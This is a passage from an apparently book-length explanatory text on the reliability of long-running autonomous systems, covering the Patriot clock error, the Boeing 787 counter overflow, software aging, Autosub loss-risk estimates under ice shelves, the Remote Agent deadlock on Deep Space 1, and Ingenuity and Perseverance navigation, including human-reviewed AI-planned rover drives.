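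The clock error explains why the battery did not fire, but firing might not have saved the barracks. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a later review of the Patriot's record, found strong evidence of a destroyed target in only about 9% of engagements. The review could not determine the true success rate because the Army had not collected the performance data.

### The Boeing 787's 248 days

A similar fault in the Boeing 787 had a better outcome because engineers found it in a laboratory and the regulator gave operators an exact limit. According to a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) directive published in the Federal Register (2015), a software counter in the aircraft's generator control units overflows, or becomes too large for its storage, after 248 days of continuous power. The unit then goes into a failsafe mode. The FAA did not state the counter's size, but a counter of hundredths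 of a second takes about 248 days to reach 2³¹, a common limit for a 32-bit number.

The aircraft has four main units, one for each generator on its engines. If a crew powered up all four at the same time, they would all shut down 248 days later, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, possibly in flight. Having four units protects against a random fault in one of them, but doesn't help when all four contain the same counter and started at the same moment. Starting them on different days would have made them fail on different days.

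The FAA ordered operators to switch off the aircraft's electrical power at least every 120 days. This interval allows for one missed power-down, because an operator who does the next one on time reaches only day 240. Each power-down took about an hour of work and cost an estimated $85. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) then required corrected software within 12 months. Operators therefore relied on planned power-downs for more than three years before the permanent repair became compulsory.

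The Patriot's error grew steadily, so anyone who measured the range gate after eight hours could tell that it would become a problem. The 787 behaves the same on day 247 as on day 1, so observing the aircraft does not reveal the problem with its counter.

### Software aging and planned restarts

When a program fails more often the longer it runs, engineers call it software aging. *Detection, Classification and Prevalence of Self-Admitted Aging Debt* (2025) distinguishes this runtime aging from the slower process by which years of changes make software hard to maintain. The usual causes of runtime aging are rounding errors that build up and resources, such as memory or open files, that the program never releases. *A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation* proves, for a mathematical model of a program, that the failure rate settles to a constant if no resources leak and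 rises as leaks accumulate. AI agents can also build up errors in their working memory during long tasks.

Software aging is common in programs that pass ordinary tests. Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues (2026), in *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications*, had AI models write four server programs in each of three programming languages. All twelve passed functional tests, and the researchers then ran each for 48 hours under steady load. Memory use rose significantly in eleven. The fastest growth was about 4.4 megabytes an hour, which would fill the test machine's 16 gigabytes in roughly five months. The researchers measured the whole machine's memory, so some of the growth may have come from outside the programs. Programs written by people showed similar trends, so AI authorship is probably not the cause.

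The standard remedy is to restart the program before it fails. Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995), in *Software rejuvenation*, defined this as ending a program gracefully and immediately restarting it in a clean internal state, preferably when its workload is low. The survey boat might do this on a calm night, far from the ferry lanes.

Whether restarts help depends on how the failure rate changes with age. Suppose a daily restart returned each of the three imaginary boats in the Weibull table to its first-day condition. The chance of completing a year would rise from 3 in a million to about 51% for the boat with the rising failure rate, and stay at 2.55% for the boat with the constant rate. For the boat with the falling rate, it would drop from 35% to about 2 in a billion, because that boat would repeat its riskiest day 365 times. Operators therefore need to know whether failures come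 from long running or from starting up.

A restart also clears only what the program keeps in temporary memory. One of the image-conversion programs that Santos and colleagues tested deletes its temporary files only if the conversion succeeds. Files left by failed conversions stay on the disk even after a restart.

Somebody also has to remember to restart the system. In September 2004 air traffic controllers in southern California lost radio contact with aircraft for more than three hours because a technician had not done a reset that was due every 30 days. The Los Angeles Times, in *FAA to Probe Radio Failure*, reported that the backup system failed too, because someone had configured it incorrectly. Aircraft came too close to each other at least five times, and the failure disrupted about 800 flights. The FAA had discovered the fault after upgrading its computers a year earlier and was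 testing a permanent repair in Seattle. An unattended machine can restart itself on a timer, but then the timer and the start-up sequence have to work every time.

### What an endurance test can catch

The most direct test is to run the system without a restart for at least as long as the mission. Adding up shorter runs does not work. Suppose testers had run a Patriot for eight hours a thousand times, restarting it each time, and it had tracked every simulated Scud. By the 3/T bound, they could claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 3 in 8,000 hours, which implies at least a 96% chance of running 100 hours without failure. The real chance was zero, because the fault always appeared after about 20 hours.

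The test also has to use realistic targets and check that the system's output is correct. For a target at Mach 2, the speed of the aircraft the Patriot was built to stop, the range gate would have shifted by only about 110 metres after 48 hours of running. If the gate was the same size for aircraft as for Scuds, a two-day test against aircraft would not have revealed the error. The battery at Dhahran would have passed a test that checked only whether the computer was still running, even after 100 hours. According to Saǧlam, the crew there was expecting the missile because a unit further forward had tracked it, but their screens did not show it.

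When a full-length run would take too long, testers can measure a trend and extend it, as the Army could have done with the Israeli data. This method detects steady growth in memory use or timing error but can miss problems that begin late. In a 50-hour test in *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (2025), response times fell at first and began a steady rise only near hour 25, so in a one-day test the program would have appeared to be getting faster. Trends are also hard to interpret once a system is in service. *Adaptive Detection of Software Aging under Workload Shift* (2025) observes that methods that learn to detect software aging generally assume that incoming data keep the same pattern. If the boat's memory use rises in July, the cause may be a memory leak or an increase in the number of yachts it has to track.

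A counter overflow shows no trend, but testers can find it quickly by setting the counter close to its limit before the test begins. They can then see within an hour what would happen on day 248. They can also speed up some leaks by sending a program a month's worth of requests in a day, but this doesn't speed up errors that depend on elapsed time. Both shortcuts work only for counters and resources that testers think to examine. Reading the code can reveal more of them, and for the Patriot, the size of the registers was enough to calculate the error at any running time.

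Endurance tests are worst at finding faults that need both a long run and an unusual event. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (2021) cites research by Ratliff and colleagues, who found that hard-to-reproduce faults tend to involve about one more interacting factor than simple ones. Santos and colleagues sent their programs the same requests in a fixed rotation for 48 hours, which makes a trend easy to see but adds few new combinations of events. If the boat's software leaked a little memory only when fog made the camera reset, a six-month continuous run in a clear indoor tank would not reveal the leak.

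## Risk of loss by distance and environment for the Autosub submarines

A Patriot crew could clear the clock error by restarting the computer, but nobody can restart or repair a submarine that has stopped under an ice shelf. Britain's National Oceanography Centre in Southampton designs and operates the Autosub series of uncrewed research submarines, which engineers call autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs). In open water, a faulty submarine can surface and report its position to a ship. Under an ice shelf, the floating edge of a continental ice sheet, it has to find its own way out, because the ice is typically about 180 metres thick even at its seaward end.

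Autosub2 was lost on 16 February 2005 during its second mission under the Fimbulisen ice shelf in Antarctica, having completed the first. Griffiths and Trembanis's *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss* places it under 250 metres of ice, about 15 kilometres inside the shelf. The National Oceanography Centre's *Missing in Action* reports that a beacon gave the team its exact position, but they had no way to recover it.

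Without the wreck, the official inquiry could not establish the cause. *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) states that the board considered a loss of power and an abort command equally likely. An abort command makes the submarine give up its mission and head for the surface, which is safe in open water but strands it under ice. The board estimated a 52% chance that the fault originated in manufacture or assembly, and a 25% chance that it originated in maintenance. It also criticised the design team for having no formal procedure for assessing reliability or technical risk.

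The engineers already had statistics on faults. *On the Reliability of the Autosub Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (Griffiths, Millard and colleagues, 2001) examined the logs of 240 missions and found that a serious fault occurred under way about once in 22 missions. Human error caused most of the faults, and the submarine's autonomy was rarely to blame. To work out the loss rate from the fault rate, engineers also need to know how often a given fault would lead to the loss of the submarine, which depends on where the fault happens.

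### Ten experts and 63 faults

By 2007 scientists had funding to send the next submarine, Autosub3, under an Antarctic ice shelf. It developed a fault about every 32 kilometres in trials, some of which deliberately put it under severe strain. None of the trials had ended in a loss or taken place under an ice shelf, so for *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* (2008), Brito, Griffiths and Trembanis asked ten specialists from outside Britain to judge 63 faults from missions of 1.5 to 302.5 kilometres. The faults ranged from a loose rudder that the crew found on deck to a line that jammed the propeller.

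For each fault, eight of the experts estimated how likely the submarine was to be lost if the fault happened in a given environment. Their estimates became the risk model. The model excluded answers to a differently worded version of the question, which came from the other experts and one of the eight. The four environments were open water, a busy coastal bay, sea ice up to two metres thick with an icebreaking ship nearby, and an ice shelf. The experts knew that only two such submarines had gone under an ice shelf, and that neither had survived.

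Each expert also rated their own confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The study used these ratings as weights and combined the answers in two ways. The linear pool is the ordinary weighted average:

P = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₈p₈) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₈)

where p is an expert's probability of loss and w is the weight. The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the probabilities, which reduces the influence of a single high answer. The table gives both results for the median fault and for one particular fault, a failure of the homing system:

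| Environment | Median fault, linear | Median fault, logarithmic | Homing failure, linear | Homing failure, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 1.8% | 0% | 2.1% | 0.65% |
| Coast | 2.1% | 0.5% | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| Sea ice | 8.8% | 1.8% | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Ice shelf | 17% | 2.3% | 47.8% | 24% |

In the homing failure, Autosub3 was supposed to steer towards a signal from the ship but headed off in an uncontrolled direction. Its receivers were uncalibrated, and a message had gone missing on its internal network. The team stopped it with an acoustic command. The experts thought these two defects were unlikely to cause a loss in open water, where a ship that keeps track of a runaway submarine can chase it, but they gave almost even odds of losing it under an ice shelf.

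The gap between environments is widest for the worst faults. Under the linear pool, the most dangerous twentieth of the faults each have at least a 4.9% chance of causing loss in open water and at least a 75% chance under an ice shelf. An open-water record can therefore look reassuring even when it contains several faults that would probably cause the loss of the submarine under ice.

### Where the experts disagreed

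In Brito and Griffiths's *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, one expert's estimates of the chance of loss under an ice shelf averaged 7% over all the faults, and another's averaged 39%. For open water, the experts' averages ranged from 0.2% to 7%.

Some of the experts' disagreement came from reading the same few lines of text differently. The crew had found and repaired a loose rudder before launch, and six experts rated the risk below 1%. The other two assumed that nobody had noticed it until the submarine was under way. For sea ice, two experts put the chance of loss at 70% and three at 5% or less. They also disagreed about coasts. One expert thought a stray submarine would be easier to find there because it might wash up on a beach, while others worried about rocks and ships.

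Brito and colleagues listed sixteen places where experts should review their answers, mostly because of misunderstandings. They expected the revisions to lower the estimated risk, but based the study's forecasts on the original answers.

The choice of pool matters even more. For the homing failure in open water, three experts answered 0.1%, four answered 1% and one answered 10%. That one answer accounts for about three quarters of the linear average. The logarithmic pool has the opposite weakness, because a single answer of zero makes the result zero whatever the other experts think. This happened for 35 of the 63 faults in open water, which is why the median there is 0%. Under an ice shelf, the choice of pool changes the median from 17% to 2.3%, a larger difference than that between open water and sea ice.

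Brito and colleagues chose the linear pool because an expert's zero often means only "very unlikely". That seems the better choice for a submarine that nobody can recover. They also split the experts into optimists and pessimists and calculated a separate forecast for each group.

### A survival curve by distance

The next step was to turn the ratings into a chance of surviving a mission of a given length. Medical statisticians do this for patients with the Kaplan-Meier method, which multiplies together the proportions who survive each successive death. It needs a definite outcome for every patient, but each Autosub3 fault had only a probability of loss. Brito and colleagues therefore extended the formula:

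S(r) = product of (1 − P(eᵢ)/nᵢ) over all faults at distances rᵢ less than r

Here S(r) is the chance of surviving to distance r, P(eᵢ) is the experts' probability that fault i would lead to a loss, and nᵢ is the number of missions still running just before that distance. If every P is either 0 or 1, this is the ordinary Kaplan-Meier formula. Here is how it works for five imaginary missions, each of which ends at the distance shown:

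| Distance | How the mission ended | Missions still running | Factor | Chance of surviving past this distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | Fault with a 50% chance of loss | 5 | 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.90 | 90% |
| 40 km | No fault | 4 | 1 | 90% |
| 80 km | Fault with a 20% chance of loss | 3 | 1 − 0.2/3 = 0.933 | 84% |
| 150 km | No fault | 2 | 1 | 84% |
| 200 km | Fault with a 10% chance of loss | 1 | 1 − 0.1/1 = 0.90 | 75.6% |

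The mild fault at 200 kilometres lowers the curve by the same factor as the severe one at 10 kilometres, because only one mission got that far. At long distances, such a curve therefore depends on very few missions. Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010), in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, later derived confidence limits for the formula. These limits account for the scatter in the data, but not for errors in the experts' judgements.

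By the optimists' estimates, Autosub3's chance of surviving under an ice shelf drops by about 10 percentage points in the first 30 kilometres and by only about 2 over the next 70. Its estimated failure rate therefore falls with distance, as it does for the first boat in the earlier Weibull table. Griffiths and colleagues had found the same pattern in the first Autosub.

All of this comes from the history of one submarine at a time. Critics of the earlier Autosub work objected to that and to its reliance on Griffiths, who was close to the development team, as the only judge of the faults. Asking outside experts dealt with the second objection. Griffiths and Trembanis answer the first by arguing that a thorough record of one vehicle's whole life is valuable in itself. It probably is for forecasting that vehicle's risk of loss, though the vehicle keeps changing. Engineers changed 30 to 40% of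 the first Autosub's real-time software during its four years of missions.

### The monitoring run

If most of the danger comes early, the submarine can complete the early part of its mission somewhere safe. It first runs in open water while the ship tracks it, and goes under the ice only if nothing has gone wrong. Griffiths and colleagues worked out an example in 2001 in which a submarine's chance of a fault on the rest of a 150-kilometre mission falls from 40% to 35% if it completes the first 10 kilometres without one.

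The benefit depends on the overall failure rate falling with distance. The rate for each mission need not fall, as with the mixed fleet of survey boats. If some missions start with a badly fitted connector, the run will tend to expose those connectors.

For the expedition to Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica, planned for early 2009, Brito and colleagues fitted a Weibull curve to the ratings and forecast the chance of losing Autosub3 in four possible campaigns. A short mission covers 60 kilometres under the ice shelf and a long one 120. The ranges run from the optimists' forecast to the pessimists':

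| Missions under the ice shelf | Forecast without precautions | Monitoring run before each dive | Optimists' forecast with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three short, no sea ice in front | 29–63% | 28 km | 10% |
| Three short, with sea ice | 47–85% | 33 km | 17% |
| Three short and three long, no sea ice | 57–90% | 43 km | 20% |
| Three short and three long, with sea ice | 72–97% | 48 km | 23% |

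At Autosub3's speed of 1.7 metres per second, the runs take 4.5 to 8 hours. The other main precaution in the forecasts was redesigning an actuator that had failed on one mission, after which the team removed that mission's faults from the record.

The centre's director, who was the submarine's "responsible owner", set the highest acceptable risk for the four campaigns at 10%, 17%, 20% and 23%. The limits took account of what the submarine cost to buy, run and replace. The forecasts in the last column equal these limits because the team chose each monitoring distance to bring the forecast down to the limit. A longer monitoring distance would have lowered the risk further, but the team considered the extra ship time unnecessary.

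The final forecasts also depend on very few opinions. Brito and colleagues calculated the effect of the precautions only for the optimists, and for ice shelves they had classed just two of the eight experts as optimists. The director therefore accepted a risk of 10 to 23% based on two people's views of the most dangerous part of the expedition. The pessimists' figures started much higher, so the same monitoring runs would probably not have brought them within the limits.

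### Under Pine Island Glacier in 2009

The expedition found no sea ice in front of the glacier, which was unusual. After a test run, Autosub3 completed three missions, each with 60 kilometres under the ice. On the fourth it was supposed to go 60 kilometres in, but at 55 kilometres its collision avoidance failed and it hit the ice. The collision damaged its nose and some of its instruments, and it abandoned the mission and navigated back to the meeting point in open water.

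A monitoring run could not have prevented this, because open water has no ice to hit. The 63 faults also came from open-water missions, so the experts could judge what a jammed propeller would mean under ice, but nobody had asked them about a hazard that exists only there.

The damage was easy to repair, and the submarine had discovered a ridge about 300 metres high under the glacier, so the scientists asked for two more missions of about 100 kilometres each under the ice. Three of the centre's experts estimated that a collision like the one on the fourth mission had a 58% chance of causing a loss. The team added this estimate to the record and fitted a new Weibull curve, with a shape k of 0.57 and a scale η of 3,055 kilometres. Brito and Griffiths report a risk of loss of about 5% for each mission and 9% for the two together, given a 48-kilometre monitoring run. The director approved both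 missions.

These figures look too low. By the survival formula, a submarine that has completed a run of y kilometres is lost in the next x kilometres with probability

1 − exp[(y/η)^k − ((x + y)/η)^k]

With y = 48 and x = 100, this gives about 8% for one mission and 15% for both. The published figure of 5% follows only if the 48 monitored kilometres count as part of the 100, although the submarine would cover them before going under the ice. If the forecasts before the expedition counted distance the same way, they were also too low. The monitoring run still lowers the risk, which would be about 13% for 100 kilometres without one.

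Autosub3 returned from both missions, and in all it covered 510 kilometres under the ice on six science missions. Its return is weak evidence for the forecast 20% risk of loss, because a submarine with a 50% risk would also have returned half the time. The return favours the lower figure by odds of only 1.6 to 1, and the collision suggests that the submarine was nearly lost.

### Adjusting the ratings for other conditions

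The method's clearest practical drawback is the effort it takes. The eight experts gave 1,863 judgments, which covered only one kind of sea ice and one kind of ship. In *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* (2016), Brito and Griffiths adapt these judgments to new conditions with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities at each step. The user enters the thickness of the ice, the proportion of sea it covers and the ship's icebreaking class, and the network adjusts each fault's probability of loss.

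The method was applied to two real sets of ice measurements. Off Greenland in 2004, where ice mostly covered less than a third of the sea, the median risk of loss from a fault fell from the 3–10% band to the 1–3% band. In the Amundsen Sea, off Antarctica, ice about two metres thick covered the whole sea and the ship could barely move. The risk from the worst faults there rose from the 3–10% band to the 20–30% band, and the overall pattern of risk came close to what the experts had judged for an ice shelf.

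Brito and Griffiths set the tables themselves so that the network would reproduce the experts' ratings in the conditions the experts had considered. They tested whether it behaved sensibly, for example whether the risk rose with thicker ice, but did not compare it with actual losses. The network therefore extends the experts' opinions consistently, but any errors in those opinions carry over to it.

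### The loss of Ran and the move to longer missions

Ran, a seven-metre submarine belonging to the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, had a long record under ice before it was lost. In 2022 it spent 27 days travelling more than 1,000 kilometres back and forth under the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica, according to the university's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*. It returned in January 2024 and disappeared on the expedition's last planned mission. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, the research programme it was working for, reports that it did not come up at the meeting point and that searches with acoustic instruments, a helicopter and drones found nothing. The cause remains unknown.

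The team carefully built up Ran's missions in stages, starting outside the ice and near the seabed, and used what they learned to plan the next stage. But Ran had no continuous contact with the ship once it was under the ice. For an observer who knows only that a vehicle has travelled 1,000 kilometres without a loss, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a record without losses puts the chance of completing another 100 kilometres at 91%, which leaves about a one in eleven chance of loss.

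Ran's replacement, Ran II, is due in the winter of 2026/27. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*, it will have better navigation and more robust decision support for emergencies. These changes address the part of the mission that a monitoring run cannot cover.

Designers are also building submarines for much longer missions. Operators are sending them beyond open water to sea ice and rugged coasts, which raises the risk of loss, according to the review *Failure Modes and Reliability Analysis of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2025). At a workshop in November 2014, the Southampton centre again asked experts to estimate the chance of losing a submarine, this time its own long-endurance Autosub Long Range on an upcoming campaign in the north-east Atlantic (Brito, 2015, *Reliability Case Notes No. 9. Autosub Long Range risk assessment report*).

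A monitoring run reduces the risk of loss much less on a very long mission. If Autosub3's last fitted curve held for a 2,000-kilometre mission under an ice shelf, five times the vehicle's actual range, a 48-kilometre run beforehand would cut the risk only from 54% to 50%. For a 100-kilometre mission, the same run cuts the risk by more than a third. The 2,000-kilometre estimate also extrapolates far beyond the data, since the longest mission the outside experts considered was 302.5 kilometres. A fault that takes 1,000 kilometres to develop, such as slow corrosion or bearing wear, would not appear in those data.

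## Spacecraft software far from repair, from Remote Agent to the Mars vehicles

Like a submarine under an ice shelf, a spacecraft is out of a mechanic's reach, but it can usually send data home and receive new software. Its operators can study a fault, change the program and try again, as long as the fault leaves the craft working. To make that more likely, engineers give most spacecraft a safe mode. After a serious fault, the craft stops its planned work, keeps its power and radio link going, and waits for instructions from Earth.

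### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

NASA launched the probe Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies. One was Remote Agent, a program that received goals from Earth instead of a timed list of commands. Its planner turned the goals into a schedule, its executive carried it out, and a program called Livingstone diagnosed faults and recommended repairs.

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how the team tested Remote Agent. One of the most realistic test rigs allowed only ten tests in four weeks, because it ran in real time and other teams needed it too. The team therefore ran most tests on simpler simulators, the fastest of which ran at seven times real speed. It kept the realistic rigs mainly for the events it expected in flight. By its own count, the team found and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months.

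The planner's tests covered every pair of parameter values, which exposed many bugs but missed some that appeared only with certain combinations of three values. For example, the planner could run out of time for certain combinations of the engine's start-up time, the wait until the next navigation pictures and the length of the turn in between. The testers had also assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, when real ones could take over an hour.

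As the flight approached, the team became reluctant to fix the bugs it found, because every fix changed a program that had already been through several rounds of testing. A review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten. The team often left a bug in place and arranged the flight plan to avoid triggering it.

The original schedule was a 12-hour trial using a plan made on Earth, followed by a six-day run with planning on board. The project's managers later had the six-day run cut to two days. On 6 May 1999 a fault unrelated to Remote Agent put the probe into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. With less time left, the managers skipped the 12-hour trial. A single command, from the ground or from the probe's own fault protection, could still shut Remote Agent off.

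Remote Agent took control on 17 May. About 20 hours later, the team noticed that the software had not ordered the ion engine to stop thrusting as planned.

### A signal in the wrong instant

The executive contained two threads, parts of a program that run side by side, and each had to wait for signals from the other. A counter recorded how many signals had arrived, so that a thread would not miss one while it was busy. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reproduce the faulty loop, which worked like this:

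1. Thread A compares the counter with the number it last recorded.
2. If the number has not changed, A goes to sleep until the next signal.
3. Once there has been a signal, A records the new number, signals thread B and returns to step 1.

The problem arose if B's signal arrived between steps 1 and 2, when A was about to sleep but still awake. The signal had no effect, and A then slept. B was waiting for a signal that A would send only after waking, so both threads waited forever, a condition called deadlock. The remedy is to make steps 1 and 2 a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt.

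The deadlock had not occurred in more than 300 hours of system tests. By the 3/T bound, 300 hours without a failure put the failure rate below one per 100 hours, which still allows up to a 38% chance of failure in two days. The bound also assumes that the tests reproduced the timing of the flight. Havelund and colleagues point out that testers do not control the order in which threads run, and that this order is very sensitive to what else the computer is doing. More hours on the same rig might have repeated the same few orders.

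### The same error, two years earlier

Havelund's group at NASA's Ames Research Center had found an error of this form in another part of the executive in 1997. The group used a model checker called SPIN, which goes through every possible order of the threads' steps. This works only if the number of possible states is small enough, so the group reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks. The checks took at most 20 seconds and covered up to 200,000 states.

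SPIN exposed five errors, four of them in the timing between threads. The developers agreed that testing would not have found them. The group had recommended a critical section for the error that later recurred in flight.

The group checked only part of the executive because it was trying out the method and had no resources to do more. A wider check would have missed the faulty loop anyway, because the programmers wrote it after the 1997 check ended. A proof covers only the code that was modelled, but an error found in that code can show engineers what to look for in new code. Searching for the same pattern before launch would probably have taken little effort. After the deadlock, the Ames group received the source code without being told where the error was. It picked out about 700 suspicious lines, partly because it recognised the pattern, and the model checker confirmed the deadlock within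 two days.

### Four days to recover

The executive was stuck, but the rest of the probe was healthy. The team used the executive's low-level commands to gather information, ended the run, and by Tuesday afternoon had traced the problem to the missing critical section. Remote Agent had met about 70% of its objectives. Overnight, the team designed and tested a six-hour plan to meet the rest, along with a software patch.

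The project's managers accepted the plan but refused the patch, which they considered insufficiently tested. They thought the deadlock was very unlikely to return within six hours. Counting ground tests and flight together, there had been one deadlock in about 320 hours, which implies a risk of only 2%. But if the timing in flight differed from that on the ground, the better guide is one deadlock in 20 hours of flight, which implies a risk of about 26%. Nobody had the data to choose between these figures. The decision was still sensible because the team had a contingency procedure that would save most of the objectives if the deadlock came back.

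The six-hour run on Friday met all the remaining objectives but uncovered another fault. Some supporting software failed to confirm a change in the ion engine's state, and Remote Agent correctly stopped the engine's start-up.

### Ingenuity's timestamps

A helicopter in flight cannot stop and wait for instructions, so safe mode is of little use to it. NASA's Ingenuity reached Mars with the Perseverance rover in February 2021. It was planned to make up to five flights in about a month, but made 72 in nearly three years.

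Ingenuity's sixth flight, on 22 May 2021, almost ended in a crash. The helicopter estimated its movement by adding up measurements of acceleration and rotation. Small errors accumulate quickly, so the software corrected the estimate 30 times a second with a picture of the ground. It used the picture's timestamp to predict where rocks and ripples should appear, then compared the prediction with the picture.

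According to NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, one picture went missing about 54 seconds into the flight, and every later picture carried the wrong time. At its planned speed of 4 metres per second, Ingenuity moved 13 centimetres between pictures, so if the times were off by one picture, each correction was wrong by about that much. The flight controller kept reacting to errors that did not exist, and the helicopter swung back and forth, tilting by more than 20 degrees. Unlike the Patriot's clock error, this timing error appeared all at once, so there was no trend to measure.

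Ingenuity landed about five metres from its target. Its designers had made the controller tolerate large errors, including errors in timing, and the first five flights had never needed all of that margin. They had also programmed the helicopter to ignore the camera during the last part of the descent to keep the motion estimate smooth, which removed the false corrections just before touchdown.

The team suspected that taking colour pictures had caused the glitch, so it stopped taking them in flight until it could update the navigation software. The original software also treated the ground as flat. A larger update in late 2022 added the use of elevation maps and the ability to steer away from hazards when landing.

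Software updates could not help Ingenuity navigate over ground without features for its camera to track. On 18 January 2024 the helicopter made a short vertical flight over smooth sand ripples, and its software found too few features to correct its estimate of speed. NASA's engineers concluded that the helicopter most likely came down while moving sideways and hit the sand hard enough to break its rotor blades. They had designed the navigation for flat, pebbly ground, which suited the first five flights, but each mission extension took Ingenuity further from that kind of terrain.

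### Perseverance's own driving

Perseverance ran into the same weakness later that year and survived it by stopping. The rover uses visual odometry, which measures its progress by tracking features from one picture to the next. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, report that this works 99.83% of the time. But it failed 34 times on one 75-metre stretch of ground with few visible features. That stretch made up about 0.2% of the distance driven but accounted for 42% of all visual odometry failures up to December 2025. Failures per metre were about 400 times as frequent there as elsewhere, so the average success rate greatly understated the risk on that ground.

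On the first two drives across it, the rover detected the failures and halted. For the third, the planners switched off the usual halt and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose 20 metres because the rover can still free itself after driving that far without making progress, and the ground had proved firm. Tracking returned to normal after 26 metres.

On most drives, people on Earth choose waypoints and the rover finds its own way between them. It builds a map from stereo images and steers around large rocks and steep slopes. According to NASA, it does not recognise sand, so planners mark sandy areas as keep-out zones.

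Maimone and colleagues put the autonomous share of the rover's driving at over 90%. In their breakdown by driving mode, however, the rover avoided obstacles by itself for about 75% of its driving and followed a path sent from Earth for another 23%. The figure of over 90% probably includes drives on which the rover examined the terrain without choosing the route.

Errors in the rover's estimate of its position also build up over longer drives. In 2022 it covered 510 metres over three Martian days on a single plan, which NASA considered harder than three separate one-day drives, partly because uncertainty about its position grows along the way. To correct these errors, the rover matches its pictures against a map made from orbit. It does the matching on a fast commercial processor that was originally installed for communicating with Ingenuity and whose memory has no protection against radiation.

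That memory has begun to fail. Engineers first noticed that repeated runs on identical data gave positions that differed by less than a millimetre. They traced this to at least 46 unreliable bits, which flipped more often when warm. New software avoids the known bad areas, runs the calculation more than once and accepts a position only if two answers agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. In February 2026 the first attempt at a full run failed a memory check, the next two agreed, and the rover adopted the result. Repeating the calculation catches memory errors because they rarely produce the same wrong answer twice, but it would not catch a mistake in the map, which every run uses.

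Since October 2023, Perseverance has also had On Board Planner, a later version of the idea behind Remote Agent. It rearranges the rover's activities according to how long each one actually takes (Chien, Francis and Gaines, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, 2026). Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a gain in scientific productivity of more than 10%.

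### The AI-planned drives of December 2025

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that AI models had planned. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, used Anthropic's Claude models to plan the routes on Earth before the drives. The models did not steer the rover.

JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that the model studied orbital images and slope data, identified boulder fields and sand ripples, and plotted a path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers first gave it data and experience from years of driving. The model then built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

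Engineers ran the commands through a digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. The simulation tested whether the commands were compatible with the flight software and predicted where the rover would end up and what hazards it might meet. Rover drivers also reviewed the routes. Ground-level images gave them a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, so they adjusted the route there.

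JPL and Anthropic describe the human role differently. JPL writes that the AI created the route without input from human route planners, using the same imagery and data they use. Anthropic reports that the drivers changed the route and that the model had not seen the ground-level pictures. Anthropic's admission that people corrected the route is credible because it goes against the company's interest in making its model look capable.

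This procedure avoids the hardest part of assuring a learned system, which is predicting how it will behave in general. The engineers only had to judge two finished routes, with time to do it, and the rover's own hazard detection remained available for what they missed. Two good drives provide almost no evidence of how often the model would propose a dangerous route. That matters little while people check every route, but Anthropic reports that the engineers estimate the model will halve planning time, making room for more drives. If reviewers come to check more routes in less time, the model's error rate will matter more.

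### Extending a mission in stages

NASA designed Perseverance to drive 20 kilometres. collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) reports that by 11 October 2026 the rover had driven 45.22 kilometres, farther than any other vehicle on another world. Its latest mission extension runs to the end of 2028, and engineers have requalified it for a total of 100 kilometres.

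The driving record alone would not justify that figure. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a record without failures, driving 45.22 kilometres without losing the rover gives it a 45% chance of reaching 100 kilometres. The engineers' extra confidence comes from tests on Earth. They originally ran the wheel motors for 40 kilometres, twice the planned distance, and have now run them for 150. That is a smaller margin, one and a half times the 100 kilometres now planned, and it covers motor wear but not sand or software.

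Data from Mars in turn improved the tests. During requalification, the engineers found that the rover used its brakes much more than they had modelled, so they changed how the motors start each day to reduce wear. Such changes carry risks. An earlier adjustment, meant to prevent abrupt braking, triggered false fault reports from the steering motors, and the engineers had to adjust the settings again.

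Extending a mission this way depends on people accepting that the machine may be lost. Ingenuity had met its goals after five flights, so later flights were a bonus, and its crash injured nobody. An operator whose machine works among people cannot extend its use on the same basis, because a failure in the third year could kill someone.

It also takes a lot of skilled labour. Perseverance's robotic operations team has had up to 60 engineers for one rover, with test hardware on Earth and a detailed simulation. The team can examine a single failed drive in depth. A company with thousands of vehicles would have to automate most of that work, and a small operator might not be able to afford it.

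Finally, a system can pause only if its surroundings allow it. Deep Space 1 spent about a week recovering from safe mode and still reached its asteroid, and a rover can stay parked on Mars while engineers debate how to deal with sand. But a ship that stops in a busy channel becomes a hazard to other ships.

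## Uncrewed naval ships that spend weeks at sea

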